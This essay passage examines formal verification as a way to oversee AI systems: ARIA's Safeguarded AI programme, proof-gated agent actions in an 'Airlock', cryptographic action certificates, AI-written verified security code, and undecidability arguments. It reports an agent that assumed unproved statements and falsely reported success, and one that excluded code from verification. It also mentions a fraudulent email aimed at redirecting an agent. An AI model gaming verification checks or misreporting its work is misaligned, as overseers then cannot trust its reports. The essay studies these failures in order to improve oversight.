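The most practical reply is to require proofs of narrower properties. For example, a DNA synthesis machine could make only sequences that carry a digital signature from a licensed laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware could check these signatures. A proof could show that the machine follows this rule, but people at the laboratory would still have to judge whether each sequence is harmless. Engineers already write formal models for narrow settings such as aircraft controllers, where they know or can control the conditions.

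### How the UK's Safeguarded AI programme changed

The largest public test of these ideas has also moved towards narrower uses. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

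In November 2025 the programme cancelled the part meant to develop specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple, then its director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 his successor, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. The programme had moved £18 million into open-source tools for building and checking formal models. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

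Its first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between facilities such as power stations. A US military research project called HACMS is a good precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists work on certifying AI agents and on proofs about neural networks, and shows funding for cybersecurity still open. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

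Under the new plan, the programme is working mainly on problems where someone can write the specification, though this doesn't show that gatekeepers for general AI are impossible. Even for these problems, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, most of what people still have to trust will be specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases that a specification omits.

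### A proof for every action

An AI agent that books hotels or pays invoices could supply a proof for each action instead of one about its whole future, and the overseer would never have to look inside the agent. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) developed such a system in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. The two parties to a job write a formal contract, and the agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. To use a tool, such as a booking service, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

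In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract allows the agent to commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so the agent can't prove that the booking complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks it. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It can block both actions without detecting the agent's motive or recognising the fraud.

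The agent can't see everything that affects whether an action keeps the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require each proof to cover every possibility that the agent can't exclude. Roughly, the agent has to prove that

for every hidden state that fits what the agent can see, and every response that the tool's model allows, the contract holds throughout the action

Suppose the agent has already committed €900, and the booking service adds a fee that the agent learns only afterwards. In the tool's model, the fee is at most €50. If a hotel costs €1,060, the total could reach €2,010, so no proof exists, even if the actual fee would have been €20. If the hotel costs €1,040, the total can't exceed €1,990, and the Airlock allows the booking. But if the service actually charges €100, the total is €2,040, and the agent breaks the limit despite having a valid proof.

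The guarantee therefore assumes that the real hidden state is one the model allows, that the tools behave as described, and that the agent can affect what the contract protects only through those tools. In the travel contract, the booking amount is meant to include any fees, so the guarantee depends on the booking service keeping to that amount. Ciliberto and colleagues state these assumptions and propose recording who is responsible for each. None of the assumptions concerns the agent, so the parties can check them once and then use any agent, including a malicious one.

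The contract can still specify the wrong thing. No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties choose an "expert", such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and agree to treat its judgement as the truth. If flattering photographs lead the expert to rate a bad hotel 8 out of 10, the agent can prove that booking it complies with the contract. The system also covers only one agent under one contract, but Großmann warns that AI systems can do harm together even when each behaves as intended. For example, 1,000 agents could each prove that they will sell no more than £10,000 of a company's shares, and together sell £10 million worth in a minute and crash the price.

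Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a way to certify an action without revealing the data behind it. The parties agree on a predicate, a formal condition that the action must satisfy, and a compiler turns it into an algebraic expression that equals zero exactly when the condition holds. An equation a = b becomes (a − b)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose a company pays an invoice only if its amount a matches the order b and the approver s is employee 4 or employee 7. The condition becomes

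(a − b)² + (s − 4)²(s − 7)² = 0

If the amounts match and employee 7 approved the payment, the left side is zero. If employee 5 approved it, the left side is 4, and the action fails. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that it has data that makes the left side zero. The recipient can check this proof without seeing the data or repeating the agent's work.

Gabbay also illustrates the difference between a true claim and one with acceptable evidence. A certificate for powers of 2 has to include the steps that lead to each result. The entry 2² = 4 is true, but the check rejects it if the certificate omits the earlier step, 2¹ = 2.

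The paper presents the mathematics and a plan, but no finished system. Gabbay says a certificate doesn't show that the policy was wise or that the compiler has no bugs. If a fraudster submits a fake order and a matching fake invoice, and employee 7 approves the payment, the agent can still certify the payment. Gabbay writes that the specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone", and leaves it to governance and risk management.

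### Defects that survived 49,280 proofs

A July 2026 project shows what can go wrong when an AI system writes both the software and its specification. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write all but a small, human-written part of about 78,000 lines of security software. The agents used SPARK, a programming language designed for verification, and an automatic prover reported which statements it could not prove. Philipp gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs.

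The prover eventually accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, the work took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer took about six weeks to build something comparable. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that AI has greatly reduced the human time this kind of verification takes.

The software still had faults:

| Fault | What exposed it |
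|---|---|
| The program for SSH, a standard for secure remote login, combined two values in the wrong order when it made encryption keys | The first encrypted message exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent program |
| FrodoKEM's encoder used two bits per number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme | Published test values for the larger versions |
| While building another scheme, ML-KEM, an agent told the prover to assume statements that it had failed to prove, then reported success | Human review |

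The SSH standard requires each key to be made by hashing K, H, X and the session ID in that order, but the agent's program hashed them in the order K, X, H, session ID. The proofs didn't catch this because they established only that the program would never fail while running, for example by reading outside an array. The opening exchange with OpenSSH still appeared to work, because that stage doesn't use the faulty keys. Testing the program only against another copy of itself would also have missed the error, because both copies would have made the same mistake.

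A proof could have revealed the fault if the specification had included the right formula. But an agent that has misread a standard may copy its misreading into the specification, and the prover would then confirm that the program matches the faulty specification. Philipp therefore recommends checks that don't depend on the agent's assumptions, such as testing whether the program can communicate with software that other people wrote.

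The number of accepted statements is a poor guide to which properties hold. Philipp's agents proved that a few basic components, such as the AES cipher, compute the right results. For the newer encryption schemes and all the communication protocols, they mostly proved only that the program would not crash or misuse memory. None of the proofs covered timing, which can leak secrets even when every result is correct. Philipp tested timing separately.

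The agent's false report of success is another example of the selection problem. The agent had to get the prover to accept the program, and adding an assumption was easier than repairing the code. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on exclusions was impossible because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be excluded. The Airlock avoids this weakness by specifying what the agent must prove and rejecting unproved assumptions. That protects the proof, but somebody still has to write the contract correctly.

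### Why mathematics is easier

AI has had its clearest successes with proofs in mathematics, where people often agree on the statement long before anyone proves it. For example, the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, dates from 1991. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day. The translation into Lean had to be accurate, but nobody had to decide what to prove. In a proof that an AI agent is harmless, most of the work is deciding exactly what statement to prove.

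Even in mathematics, the formal statement can be easier to prove than the intended one. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a theorem-proving AI system called Aristotle a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The problem concerns several different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, such as 3, 4 and 7 (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). Erdős asked whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

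Aristotle proved within hours that the answer is yes, but the version it solved counts 1 as a power, since 3⁰ = 1. A short argument settles that version:

1. List all the powers in order of size. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16.
2. If every entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, every whole number is a sum of entries.
3. For each number d, the powers smaller than an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1).
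4. Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, all the smaller entries together add up to at least x − 1, which is what step 2 requires.

The Lean proof was correct, but its argument fails for the harder version of the problem, which excludes small powers such as 1. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Erdős had left out a key condition in two of the three papers where he posed it, and nobody had noticed how easy the omission made the problem.

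An AI system that tries many problems will tend to first solve those that are easy because of a mistake in their formal statements. Suppose 20 of 1,000 formally stated open problems contain such a mistake. If the system solves all 20 and 1% of the rest, it solves about 30 problems, and two-thirds of them are misstated. In mathematics this does little damage, because experts look closely at a surprisingly easy proof and correct the statement. An overseer who runs any software with a valid proof lacks this protection unless somebody examines the specification just as critically. An unexpectedly short proof could be a useful reason to examine it.

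### What the impossibility theorems leave open

Some researchers argue that no specification would be enough, because nobody can verify a truly general AI system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses an argument like Turing's on the halting problem. Suppose a verifier could always tell whether an AI system would behave acceptably on every input. Someone could then write a system that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the answer is "aligned", and behaves well if the answer is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong either way, so no verifier can be right about every system.

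*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends this to systems that rewrite themselves and systems that supervise one another. The paper concludes that an AI system can't be both fully general and certifiably safe as it changes, and that debate and recursive reward modelling don't escape this limit. These conclusions are stronger than its main theorems support.

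For a fixed system, the paper relies on Rice's theorem. An overseer can avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting any system that comes without a proof, as with proof-carrying code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone can in principle check a single finite system, but adds that this may take far too long in the worst case. Großmann makes a similar distinction in a survey of such results. Verifying even simple properties of a common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, worst-case results don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

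The theorem is that no algorithm can always determine in advance whether the next version of a self-rewriting system will still have a safety property. It assumes that the method of rewriting turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. If the system can install a new version only after a sound checker has accepted a proof of that version's safety, this assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that restricting the changes can avoid the theorem but rules out some self-improvement.

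The paper makes the stronger claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow. Suppose a heating controller rewrites its schedule every night, but its last instruction always lowers any setting above 25 degrees to 25, and nothing can alter that instruction. One proof about that instruction shows that the final setting never exceeds 25 degrees in any version, even if the controller's behaviour changes every day.

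Another theorem concerns checkers that examine a system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. If such a checker accepts any system that behaves perfectly on those inputs, there is a system that passes but behaves badly on others, and it keeps passing as both the system and the tests change. This is a valid warning about test suites, but a proof such as the one for the price lookup covers every input, because the checker reads the program and its proof instead of sampling behaviour.

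The same difference weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument that a supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises to catch every violation, and would then need a supervisor of its own. A proof checker of a few hundred lines is far less powerful than the AI systems whose proofs it checks, yet it can reject their mistakes. The argument is stronger against a human judge who sees only a system's answers, because the answers she sees may not represent the rest.

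The theorems therefore leave open whether anyone can build a general AI system designed from the start to be verifiable. Such a system would have to find proofs for most of its useful actions in time, and the proofs would still depend on a world model and a specification that no theorem supplies. The travel agent and the verified ciphers meet these conditions for narrow tasks, but nobody has yet shown how to meet them for a system with the range of a modern language model.
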